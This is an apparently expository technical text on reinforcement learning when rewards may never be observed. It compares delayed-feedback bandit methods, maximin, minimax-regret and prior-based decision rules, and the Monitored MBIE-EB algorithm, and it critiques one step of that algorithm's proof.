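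All this requires the learner to know how long results usually take. Vernade and colleagues assume that it can find this out from past data and that the delays are the same for every action, but an agent has no past data for LEFT.

#### Doing without a cutoff

Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, drop both assumptions and allow results that never arrive. They analyse successive elimination, a method that plays all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its upper confidence bound is below another arm's lower one. If delays don't depend on rewards, its regret over T rounds is at most on the order of

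(1/q) × (regret without delays) + d(q)

for every share q, where d(q) is the time by which at least that share of each arm's results has arrived.

Suppose half of the results arrive within 10 rounds and the rest take 10,000. Setting q to one half doubles the main term and adds a delay of 10, while setting q to 1 adds a delay of 10,000. The learner doesn't have to choose q, because it uses whatever has arrived and the bound holds for every q, including the best one. If results arrive at once with probability ρ and otherwise never, the factor is 1/ρ again. Lancewicki and colleagues also proved that a learner can't avoid the factor 1/q, or some loss from the initial wait.

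UCB is more sensitive to delays than successive elimination. It keeps choosing the arm that looks best until results show otherwise, and it can do this for each arm in turn. With K arms and a fixed delay of d rounds, the delay can add regret proportional to Kd for UCB, compared with d for successive elimination. In a simulation with 20 arms, successive elimination outperformed UCB once delays reached about 200 rounds.

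A second method in the paper keeps playing any arm that has returned too few results until it catches up with the others. In a test with ten arms, it had less regret than plain elimination when the best arm returned 10 per cent of its results and the rest returned all of theirs. The extra attempts added no regret in that test because the arm with the missing results was the best one. If it had been the worst arm, each extra attempt would have added as much regret as any in the run. If an arm never returned any results, the method would keep playing it indefinitely.

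Other work bounds the extra regret caused by delays using the sum of all delays. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) gives a bound that grows with the square root of this sum, which matches earlier results for a finite number of arms. This gives no useful guarantee for LEFT. If an agent goes LEFT in each of n rounds and every result is missing until the end, the delays add up to about n²/2, and the square root of that is proportional to n.

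#### When bad results arrive later than good ones

Delays can also depend on the rewards. An owner may praise the robot on the spot and find the puddle a week later, so early results look better than the full set. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies an extreme case in which the delay is the reward, so a longer wait means a better result. The learner computes two upper estimates for each arm and uses the lower one. The first estimate counts every pending result as the best possible, and the second uses only attempts older than the maximum delay.

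Lancewicki and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. When the link between delay and reward is unknown, they count each missing result as 1 to calculate the upper bound on an arm's average reward and as 0 to calculate the lower bound. When the best arm is ahead by 0.2, their guarantee requires at least 95 per cent of results to arrive eventually. Every result of LEFT is missing, so its bounds are still 0 and 1 after any number of attempts.

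They also describe a variant of UCB that needs no results from the best arm, but its regret from delays adds up over all the worse arms. They left open whether this part of the regret could depend only on the slowest of the worse arms. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, shows that it can, up to logarithmic factors, if few enough of each worse arm's results are missing. His method relies on results from the worse arms and counts every missing result as 1. If an arm is worse than the best by Δ and less than a fraction Δ of its results are missing, its average stays below the best arm's even with every gap filled in as 1. The learner can therefore reject the worse arms one by one and end up with an arm that has never returned a result. Han also proves that if the missing fraction for the worse arms may reach Δ, every learner has regret proportional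 to T in some case.

The guarantee is loose over short runs because its largest constant exceeds 18,000. Han simulated 59 patterns of missing results. The method had less regret than Lancewicki and colleagues' method in 56 of them and tied in the other three, but a simpler optimistic rule beat it in 40.

With the three arms, the method succeeds if LEFT hides the chest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the snake is worth 0, the gold 0.918 and the chest 1. The learner always sees the results of UP and RIGHT, so it finds that both are worth less than 1 and settles on LEFT without ever seeing the chest. If LEFT hides the snake, it is worth 0.918 less than UP, but all of its results are hidden, which is over the limit. The learner then goes LEFT for the rest of the run, as the optimistic agent with a capped score does.

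## What value to assign to an outcome that stays unknown

An agent that has stopped trying to observe LEFT's reward still has to choose between LEFT and UP. If it plans with a table of rewards, it needs a value for LEFT that it will never observe. One option is to enter the lowest reward the task allows. In slides for a 2025 conference, Kazemipour and colleagues draw an agent that thinks "Better safe than sorry!" because it will never know whether LEFT leads to a snake.

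### The worst-case Mon-MDP

Suppose the agent has explored enough to know where its actions lead, the penalties for using the monitor, and every environment reward it can observe. The Mon-MDPs consistent with its observations then differ only in the rewards it can never observe, each of which could lie anywhere between limits r_min and r_max. The worst-case Mon-MDP is the one in which all of these rewards equal r_min. Kazemipour and colleagues define a minimax-optimal policy as one that is optimal in this worst case. If the agent can observe every reward, the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal one.

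Parisi and colleagues had stated the aim differently in 2024. They scored each policy by its return under the candidate that is worst for it, and looked for the policy with the highest score. This looks like a harder problem, because there can be infinitely many candidates and the worst one might differ from policy to policy.

A short argument shows that the two definitions agree. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. This number is never negative, and it is the same under every candidate, because hidden rewards don't affect where actions lead or what the agent sees. The policy's return is

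Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) + its discounted monitor rewards,

where the sum runs over all environment states and actions.

1. Lowering any hidden reward can only lower this sum or leave it unchanged. No candidate therefore gives the policy a lower return than the worst-case Mon-MDP does.
2. The worst-case Mon-MDP is itself a candidate, so the policy's return there is exactly the return it can guarantee.
3. Both steps hold for every policy, with the same worst case each time. The policy with the best return in the worst-case Mon-MDP therefore has the best guarantee.

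The agent can find this policy with the usual methods for an MDP with known rewards. In the three-armed bandit, the policy is to always go UP.

A minimax-optimal agent sometimes enters a cell whose reward it never sees. Suppose the only path to a chest worth 1 crosses one such cell, while a path to gold worth 0.1 has none. Ignoring discounting, the path to the chest guarantees 1 + r_min. If r_min is −0.1, the guarantee is 0.9, so the agent goes for the chest. If r_min is −10, the guarantee is −9, so the agent takes the gold.

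The first step of the argument holds only if the hidden rewards vary independently. Suppose LEFT and a fourth action, DOWN, each lead to a door, and the agent knows that one door hides a chest worth 1 and the other hides thorns worth −0.1. An agent that assumed the worst about both doors would go UP for a reward of 0.1. But only one door hides thorns, so an agent that picks a door by tossing a coin has an expected reward of 0.45 wherever the chest is. Kazemipour and colleagues exclude such cases by letting hidden rewards vary independently.

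### LEFT or UP under three rules

Decision theorists call this rule maximin and associate it with Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s built a theory of statistical decisions around the worst case. The two main alternatives are to maximize expected reward, using a probability for each possible world, and to minimize the greatest possible regret, which is called minimax regret.

Under the first of these, let c be the probability that LEFT hides the chest. The expected reward for LEFT is then

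c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−10) = 11c − 10,

which is more than UP's 0.1 only if c is above 10.1/11, or about 0.918.

An agent that minimises its maximum regret goes UP if it must pick one action, because going LEFT risks a regret of 10.1 per step and going UP risks 0.9. If it can choose at random, it goes LEFT about 8 per cent of the time, as in the earlier calculation. Allowing rewards between −10 and 1 doesn't change this, because each action's regret is greatest at one end of the range.

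Now suppose LEFT hides either the chest or thorns worth −0.1. Compared with going UP, going LEFT then risks losing only 0.2 and may still gain 0.9.

| Rule | LEFT may be as bad as −10 | LEFT may be as bad as −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | UP | UP |
| Minimax regret, one action only | UP | LEFT |
| Minimax regret, mixing allowed | LEFT 8% of the time | LEFT 82% of the time |
| Expected reward | LEFT if c is above 0.918 | LEFT if c is above 0.182 |

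Under maximin, the agent goes UP whenever LEFT's worst value is below 0.1. Even if that value were 0.099, the agent would give up a possible gain of 0.9 to avoid a possible loss of 0.001. Under minimax regret without mixing, the agent goes LEFT if the worst value is above −0.8, because the possible gain is then larger than the possible loss.

### Guaranteed reward or limited regret

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2009, make the case for minimax regret when a designer knows rewards only within limits. They object that maximin leads to conservative policies because it plans for the worst possible rewards. Regret counts against a policy under some set of rewards only if another policy would have done better under the same rewards. (They also call the policy with the smallest worst-case regret "minimax optimal",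 so the term means something different in their work than in the papers on Mon-MDPs.)

Their rule also limits how far a policy can fall short of any other. If a policy's greatest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whatever the true rewards are. In the original bandit, for example, always going UP earns at most 0.9 less per step than the best choice. This does not limit how low the reward itself can fall, which is what maximin protects against. Someone who needs to keep damage to the robot below a fixed level has a reason to use maximin, even if the agent then misses many gains. If a loss of 0.1 is enough to break the robot, a worst-case regret of 0.2 does not ensure that it survives.

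Regan and Boutilier compared the two rules on 20 random MDPs, each with 50 rewards known only to lie within a range. A simulated user answered questions such as whether a given reward was at least b, and each answer halved the range for that reward. Minimax regret policies lost much less than maximin policies under the true rewards. The best procedure paired minimax regret with questions about the rewards that mattered most to the current solution, and it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It also achieved a better worst-case reward than the maximin procedures, except at the very start, because its questions narrowed the most important ranges.

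This is good evidence about how to choose questions, but weaker evidence about how an agent should treat LEFT. The true rewards were drawn at random, so they were very unlikely to all be near their lower limits, and a rule that prepares for that case was bound to look too cautious. An agent also can't narrow the range of possible rewards for LEFT by acting.

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) also presents regret as a way to be robust without being overly conservative. But an agent that minimizes its greatest regret ignores how likely each world is, just as a maximin agent does. With two actions and two possible worlds, an agent that minimizes its greatest regret without randomizing between actions makes the same choice as one that gives each world a probability of one half. It goes LEFT when the possible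 gain is larger than the possible loss.

An option that the agent rejects can also change its choice between the others. Take the version with thorns, where the agent goes LEFT. Add an action DOWN whose reward is 2 if LEFT hides the thorns and −10 if LEFT hides the chest. The greatest regrets are now:

| Action | Regret if LEFT hides thorns | Regret if LEFT hides the chest | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
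| LEFT | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| UP | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| DOWN | 0 | 11 | 11 |

The agent doesn't go DOWN, but it switches from LEFT to UP, even though the rewards for LEFT and UP haven't changed in either world. Under maximin or expected reward, adding an option that the agent doesn't take can't cause this switch.

Regret is also much harder to compute in larger problems. The worst rewards for a policy depend on which other policy would have done best under them, so no single assignment is worst for every policy. Regan and Boutilier's exact method starts with a short list of reward functions and finds the policy with the least regret against that list. It then finds the reward function that makes this policy's regret greatest, adds it to the list and repeats until the list stops growing. In their tests this was practical only for small MDPs. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs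 Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) speeds up the search by considering only policies that are optimal for at least one possible reward function. The search could leave out going RIGHT, for example, because it is never optimal.

The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) attributes this result to Xu and Mannor (2009). In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) proved that finding the best single policy without random mixing remains NP-hard when the agent faces a finite list of possible MDPs. When hidden rewards vary independently, maximin requires solving only one ordinary MDP. This gives Kazemipour and colleagues' choice of rule a practical advantage, whether or not an agent should be so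 cautious.

The guarantee applies only to the average return, and mixing can make individual runs differ widely from it. The agent could choose LEFT with a probability of 8.2 per cent before every step, or make that random choice once and stick to it. If LEFT hides the snake, both methods have an expected return of about −73 with γ = 0.99. But the agent that chooses once has an 8.2 per cent chance of a return of −1,000, and otherwise gets 10. The regret calculation treats the two methods as equal because it uses only averages. The proof for the minimax-optimal policy also uses only averages, so if that policy takes an action with random results, an individual run can turn out worse than the guaranteed average.

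### A prior that experience never corrects

An agent that maximizes expected reward needs a starting probability, or prior, for the chest. The usual defence of priors, that observations correct a poor one and so limit the damage, doesn't apply when LEFT's reward is never observed. If the reward were visible, an agent that was 95 per cent sure of the chest would go LEFT once, meet the snake and never go back, and its mistake would lower its total discounted reward by 10.1. When LEFT always returns ⊥, the same agent goes LEFT at every step, and with γ = 0.99 the loss is 1,010.

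Disagreements about the prior persist because the agents never observe anything that would favour one prior over another. Choosing a prior is therefore, in effect, setting the reward for LEFT by hand. A designer who puts the probability of the chest at 0.91 expects a reward of 0.01 from LEFT, and one who puts it at 0.93 expects 0.23. The first designer's agent goes UP forever, and the second's goes LEFT forever.

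Under maximin, entering −10 for the unknown outcome has the same effect on the agent's behaviour as a prior that is certain of the snake. Defenders of maximin can reply that they are only choosing which error to guard against, not claiming that the snake is there, but the number is still a choice by the designer.

A prior is easier to defend if it rests on evidence from elsewhere. Suppose engineers have opened 200 similar rooms and found the chest in 190 of them. If the agent's room is like the others, it has a 95 per cent chance of containing the chest, and going LEFT has an expected reward of 0.45, compared with 0.1 for going UP. The agent will never observe whether the chest is in its own room, but if it ignores the engineers' evidence and goes UP, it loses an average of 0.35 per step.

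The case for using probabilities is stronger when many rewards are unknown. Suppose a robot faces a choice like this in each of 100 rooms, and each room independently has a 99 per cent chance of hiding the chest. Always going LEFT earns 89 on average, compared with 10 for always going UP. Going LEFT earns less than 10 only if at least nine rooms hide snakes, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. A maximin robot still goes UP in every room, because it plans for a snake in all 100. But if the rooms were not independent and the builder put the same thing in all of them, a robot that always went LEFT would have a 1 per cent chance of meeting 100 snakes and losing 1,000.

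Consistency is another reason to act on some prior. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing an expected value under some set of probabilities. One condition is that a person who prefers an action both when an event happens and when it doesn't should also prefer it without knowing whether the event will happen. Regan and Boutilier cite the same book for minimax regret, which they say Savage suggested but did not endorse. Savage's theorem doesn't determine which prior to use, and the agent never gets the data about LEFT that would make the choice of prior matter less.

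### Planning with a range of probabilities

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule between expected value and maximin. Their decision-maker has a set of priors, calculates each action's expected value under every prior in the set, and chooses the action whose lowest expected value is highest. The rule is the same as ordinary expected value when the set contains one prior, and the same as maximin when it contains every possible prior.

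| Probabilities of the chest in the set | Lowest expected reward for LEFT | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 only | 0.45 | LEFT |
| 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.23 | LEFT |
| 0.8 to 0.99 | −1.2 | UP |
| 0 to 1 | −10 | UP |

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preferences, as Savage had done for expected value. One of their conditions allows people to value a hedge. Someone who is indifferent between two actions may prefer a coin toss between them, but must not consider the toss worse than either action. For example, each of the two doors alone could bring the thorns, but tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees an expected reward of 0.45. Under a single prior, tossing a coin between two equally good actions is never better than taking either one.

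This answers the complaint that pessimism ignores how likely the worst case is, because a designer with good reason to think snakes are rare can leave out the priors that make them common. But the designer still has to choose the set of priors, and only its lower end affects the decision about LEFT. Whether that end should be 0.91 or 0.93 is the same dispute as before, and the agent's experience won't settle it.

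Other researchers let the designer choose how much worst-case protection to give up for better expected performance. Xu and Mannor warned in 2006 that planning for the worst case may make a policy too cautious. For uncertain rewards, their method computes every policy whose performance under the expected conditions can't improve without lowering its worst case. If the designer's best estimate for LEFT is 0.45, each extra percentage point of time spent going LEFT adds 0.0035 to the expected reward per step and lowers the worst case by 0.101.

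Mohammedalamen and Bowling use a method that draws N possible reward models at random and improves the policy according to its average result in the k worst of them. Suppose N is 10 and each draw has a 95 per cent chance of containing the chest. If k is also 10, LEFT is worth 0.45 on average and the agent goes there. If k is 1, only the worst model counts, and there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the ten contains the snake, so LEFT is worth −3.4 on average and the agent goes UP. If the chance of a chest in each draw rises to 99.9 per cent, LEFT is worth 0.89 even with k at 1, and the agent goes LEFT, whereas under maximin it would still go UP.

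### Where the lower bound comes from

Maximin requires a value for r_min, though it needs no probabilities. Kazemipour and colleagues assume that rewards have known limits, which they set at −1 and 1 in their proofs for simplicity. The agent can't learn the limit for LEFT by going there. It could use the lowest reward it has seen anywhere, but that depends on where it has been. An agent that has tried only UP would assign 0.1 to LEFT and be indifferent between LEFT and UP. An agent that has also tried RIGHT would assign −10 to LEFT, although nothing it has observed rules out −1,000.

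How much a wrong limit matters depends on the task. Going UP collects no hidden reward, so its return is 10 whatever r_min should have been. In the example with a hidden cell on the way to the chest, a limit that is too high or too low can reduce the agent's return. If the designer enters −0.1 and the cell is really worth −10, the agent crosses it and ends up with −9 instead of the calculated 0.9. If the designer enters −10 to be safe and the cell is really worth −0.1, the agent takes the gold and forgoes 0.8. A very low limit protects the guarantee, but an agent that can't avoid all hidden cells may then take long detours to cross one fewer.

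People can sometimes supply a better limit because they know what they want, even when they can't watch the robot. An owner can say how bad a puddle in the spare room would be without seeing one. Regan and Boutilier call the "observability" of reward a "convenient fiction", since rewards often reflect the preferences of particular users and have to come from them. With their yes-or-no questions, the agent can ask about any state without going there. A maximin agent choosing between LEFT and UP needs to ask only whether the reward for LEFT is at least 0.1. If the answer is yes, LEFT is at least as good as UP in every remaining world.

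In a larger task, most rewards can stay uncertain if the questions are well chosen. Regan and Boutilier also simulated a system that assigns computing resources to two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. The procedure based on minimax regret asked questions about 12 per cent of them on average, compared with 68 per cent for the maximin procedure that chose questions the same way. Regret almost disappeared after 200 questions. These results depend on the user giving correct answers, which the simulated user always did. Asking won't help if the owner doesn't know what LEFT leads to.

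Although the robot learns nothing about LEFT by acting, people can sometimes find out what is behind it, but only just before the robot starts work. Lutz and colleagues study this situation using the example of a rescue team that prepares plans for a disaster area and then gets a report on which routes are blocked. The team can't prepare a plan for every layout, because each plan requires training and approval. In the study's tests, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, often to near zero. For LEFT, two policies, one for the chest and one for the snake, remove the regret completely.

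### A treasure the agent never finds

If nobody looks and LEFT does hide the chest, a maximin agent gives up 0.9 at every step, or 90 in discounted return with γ = 0.99. Neither the agent nor anyone who judges it by its record ever finds out. An agent that goes LEFT can't discover its error either, and if the snake is there it loses 1,010. Wrongly avoiding LEFT is therefore the smaller mistake when the danger is a snake, but the larger one when it is thorns, with a loss of 90 compared with 20.

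Jerker Denrell and James March described a similar error in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one afterwards either. Learners repeat actions that went well and avoid those that went badly. If an early bad result was just bad luck, avoiding the action keeps them from collecting the results that would show it, so they become biased against new and risky options. In the earlier example with two gambling machines, suppose many agents each try both machines once and stick with the one that paid more. Half of them abandon B and go on estimating its value at 0, while the other half stay with B and learn that its value is 0.5. Their average estimate is 0.25, half the true value.

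The maximin agent also ends up with a low estimate that it never revises, but for a different reason. The agent that abandoned B inferred too much from a bad result, and a few more plays would correct its estimate, which is why exploration bonuses help with the hot stove effect. An agent that avoids LEFT has seen no bad result, and it would learn nothing about the reward from more attempts. Only underestimates of B last, because an agent that overestimates B keeps playing it and soon corrects the error. An overestimate of LEFT lasts just as long as an underestimate, and the agent keeps meeting the snake.

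## An algorithm that combines exploration with caution

An agent should assume LEFT has the lowest possible reward only after seriously trying to observe the real one. At the start it can't tell which rewards it will never see, so it has to explore and be cautious within the same run. Kazemipour and colleagues presented an algorithm that does both, Monitored MBIE-EB, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. They began with an optimistic algorithm for ordinary MDPs and made it cautious about unseen rewards. This caution discouraged exploration, so they gave the agent a separate reason to explore.

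### The starting point: MBIE-EB

Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman published MBIE-EB, short for "model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus", in 2008. "Model-based" means that the agent estimates where its actions lead as well as what they pay, and plans with both estimates. To each average reward R̄ it adds a bonus for uncertainty,

R̃(s, a) = R̄(s, a) + β/√N(s, a),

where N(s, a) is the number of times it has taken action a in state s. It then looks for values that satisfy

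Q̃(s, a) = R̃(s, a) + γ Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) max Q̃(s′, a′),

where P̄ is the estimated probability of each next state s′ and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The method for this is value iteration: start from any guess, compute the right-hand side, put the result back in, and repeat until the values settle. The agent takes the action with the highest Q̃. An action it has never taken has no average and no finite bonus, so it gets a high starting value instead.

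Under these equations, a bonus in one cell raises the value of every cell on the way to it, so the agent will cross ten familiar cells to reach one it has little data about.

### Separate bonuses

In a Mon-MDP, the agent has three things to learn, and it learns them at different speeds. Kazemipour and colleagues give each its own count:

- Nᵉ is the number of times the agent has seen the reward for this environment state and action.
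- Nᵐ is the number of times it has taken this monitor action in this monitor state.
- N is the number of times it has taken this joint action in this joint state.

The reward that the agent plans with becomes

R_basic = R̄ᵉ + βᵉ/√Nᵉ + R̄ᵐ + βᵐ/√Nᵐ + β/√N.

The first bonus is for uncertainty about the environment reward, the second for the monitor reward, and the last for uncertainty about where the joint action leads. Keeping separate counts reduces the number of rewards the agent has to learn. A 6×6 grid with five moves and the Ask monitor has 360 joint state-action pairs, but only 180 environment rewards and two monitor rewards. Once the robot has seen its score for washing a plate, it can use that score whether or not it asks next time.

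The environment bonus is the same whether or not the robot asks for a score, so it draws the robot towards an unfamiliar plate without giving it a reason to ask there. Only the bonus on the joint pair gives the robot a reason to ask, by making a request it has rarely tried look better than one it has tried often.

Kazemipour and colleagues argue that the guarantees for MBIE-EB carry over if the agent can observe every reward. The guarantees fail with LEFT for the same reason that simpler forms of optimism do. LEFT's Nᵉ stays at 0, so it keeps its high starting value and the agent chooses it forever.

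### The lowest reward for anything unseen

The remedy is to plan with the lowest possible reward wherever the agent has no observation:

R_opt = R_basic if Nᵉ > 0, and otherwise
R_opt = r_min + R̄ᵐ + βᵐ/√Nᵐ + β/√N.

The agent stays optimistic about monitor rewards and transitions, which it can always observe, and about environment rewards it has seen at least once. It now values LEFT at −10 plus some shrinking bonuses, so it goes UP.

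Unfortunately, it may do so after a single attempt. If LEFT hides the chest and shows its reward on 5 per cent of attempts, the first attempt has a 95 per cent chance of returning ⊥. In his master's thesis of August 2025, Kazemipour describes a robot that correctly waters a large flowerpot when the owner happens to be unable to reward it. Because of that one accident, the robot becomes pessimistic about watering that pot.

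Raising r_min would weaken the guarantee against the snake, so the agent needs a reason to go LEFT that doesn't depend on what the reward for going LEFT might be.

### Observe episodes

Kazemipour and colleagues supply that reason by splitting training into two kinds of episode. In an optimize episode, the agent plans with R_opt. In an observe episode, it ignores the task's rewards and plans with an artificial one for revealing something new:

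R_obs = U(N) + β_obs/√N if Nᵉ = 0, and
R_obs = β_obs/√N if Nᵉ > 0.

Here U(N) = 1 − e^(−b/N) is the upper bound, derived earlier, on the observation probability after N unanswered attempts, and the constant b sets the required level of confidence.

The thesis explains that an upper bound is necessary because the agent's average for the artificial reward is always zero. The artificial reward is in effect 1 when the agent sees an environment reward for the first time and 0 otherwise. Until the agent sees the environment reward, all its attempts have failed, and afterwards there is no more artificial reward to earn. An agent that planned with the average would have only the count bonus to guide it, so it would explore seen and unseen rewards alike.

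Because N counts joint pairs, this also solves the corridor with two coins. Suppose the agent has taken the left coin 100 times with monitoring off. With b = ln 20, the upper bound for doing so again is 3 per cent. The agent has never taken the coin with monitoring on, so that pair still has its high starting value. Value iteration propagates this value back to the button, so the agent walks to the button and pushes it. Once the agent has seen the coin's reward, Nᵉ is above zero and the incentive disappears, whether monitoring is on or off.

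A schedule κ*(k) decides how many of the first k episodes should be observe episodes, and it has to grow more slowly than k. If κ is the number so far, the agent observes when κ ≤ κ*(k) and optimizes otherwise. The whole algorithm is short:

```
κ ← 0
for each episode k = 1, 2, 3, …
    update the estimated rewards and transitions
    if κ ≤ κ*(k):
        plan with R_obs
        κ ← κ + 1
    else:
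        plan with R_opt
    follow the plan until the episode ends
```

The agent keeps the same plan for a whole episode, which simplifies the proof and saves computation.

### LEFT, episode by episode

For example, take the three arms with ten steps to an episode and κ*(k) = log₂ k, so that the agent observes in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Suppose it has already tried each arm once, that b = ln 20, and that the other bonuses are too small to matter. In optimize episodes, LEFT and RIGHT count as −10 and UP as 0.1. In observe episodes, only LEFT has any value, because the agent has already seen the rewards of the other two arms.

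| Episode | Kind | Upper bound for LEFT at the start | The agent goes | Attempts at LEFT by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe | 95% | LEFT | 11 |
| 2 | Observe | 24% | LEFT | 21 |
| 3 | Optimize | 13% | UP | 21 |
| 4 | Observe | 13% | LEFT | 31 |
| 5–7 | Optimize | 9% | UP | 31 |
| 8 | Observe | 9% | LEFT | 41 |
| 9–15 | Optimize | 7% | UP | 41 |
| 16 | Observe | 7% | LEFT | 51 |
| 17–31 | Optimize | 6% | UP | 51 |
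| 32 | Observe | 6% | LEFT | 61 |

If LEFT shows its reward on 5 per cent of attempts, the agent has a 96 per cent chance of seeing it by the end of episode 32. If the reward is 1, LEFT's score in optimize episodes rises from −10 to 1 and the agent goes LEFT from then on. If the reward is −10, the score stays at −10, and the agent stops going LEFT in observe episodes to look for the reward.

If LEFT never shows its reward, the agent never entirely stops trying it. By episode 1,024, it has spent 11 observe episodes on LEFT. If the snake is there, the agent has received 1,111 less reward than it would have by going UP, or about 0.11 less per step. By episode 1,048,576, the shortfall has grown to 2,121, but it averages 0.0002 per step over ten million steps.

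The schedule does not depend on how bad LEFT might be. Unlike the agent that solved the stopping problem, this agent makes the same number of attempts whether the danger is a snake or some thorns. R_obs contains no environment rewards, so the count bonus can even send the agent RIGHT again, to a snake it already knows about.

### The guarantee

Kazemipour and colleagues state their main result as Theorem 3.1. Choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With suitable constants, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal one on all but a limited number of steps. In symbols,

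V↓(πₜ, Sₜ) ≥ V↓*(Sₜ) − ε

for all but

Õ( |S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ) )

steps. Here V↓(πₜ, Sₜ) is the return of the agent's current policy from its current state in the worst-case Mon-MDP, and V↓* is the best return possible there. The notation Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. Earlier proofs for Mon-MDPs showed only that an agent would get there eventually, so this was the first limit on how long it takes.

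| Factor | What it stands for | Why it appears |
|---|---|---|
| \|S\| \|A\| | Joint states times joint actions | The agent may have to learn about every pair |
| H | The longest possible episode | The agent can't change its plan during an episode |
| 1/ε³ | The tolerance | Smaller errors need more observations, and the pairs that still matter become harder to reach |
| 1/(1 − γ)⁵ | How far ahead the agent looks | Small errors in the model add up over a long future |
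| 1/ρ | The smallest non-zero observation probability | Most attempts may return ⊥ |

The powers of ε and 1 − γ come from multiplying the number of attempts needed at a poorly known pair by the number of episodes needed to reach one. For its plan to be good to within ε, the agent needs each estimated reward to be accurate to about ε(1 − γ)²/6, which is 1/60,000 when ε = 1 and γ = 0.99. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the agent needs on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) observations, and 1/ρ times as many attempts. Unless the plan is already good enough, an episode reaches some poorly known pair with probability at least about ε(1 − γ), so each useful visit may take 1/(ε(1 − γ)) episodes of H steps.

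Halving ρ doubles the bound, halving ε multiplies it by eight, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000. The bound establishes that the number of bad steps grows polynomially with the number of states, rather than, for example, exponentially. It is not a forecast of training time, since the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is ten billion when γ = 0.99.

The printed formula is also too low when rewards are easy to see. The agent needs a number of visits proportional to |S| to learn the probabilities of |S| possible next states, however good the monitor is. The proof therefore gives the larger of |S| and 1/ρ, where the theorem has only 1/ρ. In a task with 100 joint states and ρ at 5 per cent, this factor is 100 in the proof but 20 in the theorem.

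The theorem always compares the agent with the minimax-optimal policy. If the chest is behind LEFT and the agent can never observe it, an agent that goes UP forever satisfies the theorem.

### Rewards too rare for the budget

One step of the proof doesn't seem to work for rewards that appear very rarely. This objection comes from reading the printed proof. Kazemipour and colleagues don't discuss it, and no referee has checked it.

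For the theorem, the schedule is a constant,

κ*(k) = m₃ = Õ( |S|² |A| / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵) ),

so the agent does all its observing at the start and then stops. This budget does not contain ρ. Kazemipour and colleagues explain that by the time the agent has learned where its actions lead, it has also learned how likely each one is to reveal its reward, to within a small error. That is true, but if the probability is smaller than the error, the agent can't tell it from zero. A reward that appears once in a million attempts is worth almost nothing in observe episodes, where the agent earns only for revealing it. In the task itself, it may be the best reward available.

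The problem is in the part of the proof about optimism, which requires the agent's planned value for each action to be at least as high as the action's true value in the worst-case Mon-MDP. Otherwise the agent may avoid a good action forever. For an action whose reward the agent hasn't seen, the proof uses the lowest possible reward on both sides of this comparison. That is correct if the reward is never observable. But the worst-case Mon-MDP lowers only the never-observable rewards, so an observable reward keeps its true value even if the agent hasn't seen it yet. If that value is 1 and the agent plans with −1, the comparison can fail.

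A bandit with two arms shows the consequence. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, as in the proof. UP gives a reward of 0, which the agent always observes, and LEFT gives a reward of 1, which it observes with probability ρ. The observe episodes contain at most m₃H steps, whatever ρ is. If ρ = 1/(100m₃H), the chance that the agent sees LEFT's reward during any of them is at most 1 per cent. If it doesn't, it values LEFT at −1 plus bonuses in optimize episodes. The bonuses prompt some further attempts, but their number grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ, which is far too slow to help when ρ is tiny. The agent will almost certainly settle on UP and get 1 less than LEFT would give at every step from then on, although the theorem limits the number of bad steps.

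So the theorem can't hold for every ρ as it stands. This matters more when the budget is small. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the proof allows for at least 100 million visits to each pair, so a reward would have to be extraordinarily rare to stay hidden. With a lower γ, the budget is much smaller and the problem starts at less extreme values of ρ.

A larger budget should fix it. If the agent makes (1/ρ) ln(|S||A|/δ) attempts at each pair that could reveal a reward, the chance of missing any observable reward is at most δ. The designer would need to know a lower bound on ρ, but the theorem already requires that, since it sets βᵉ, βᵐ and β using a quantity that contains ρ. The overall bound already contains 1/ρ, so it might still hold unchanged. A full proof would also have to show that the agent can reach each pair often enough.

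Kazemipour's thesis came out a month after the conference and gives a longer version of the proof. The budget still doesn't contain ρ, and the step for unseen rewards is the same.

### River Swim and Bottleneck

Kazemipour and colleagues compared Monitored MBIE-EB with Directed-E², the 2024 algorithm that keeps returning to the state-action pair it has visited least. They ran each experiment with 30 random seeds. Every 100 training steps, they paused learning and recorded the average discounted return over 100 test episodes, with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

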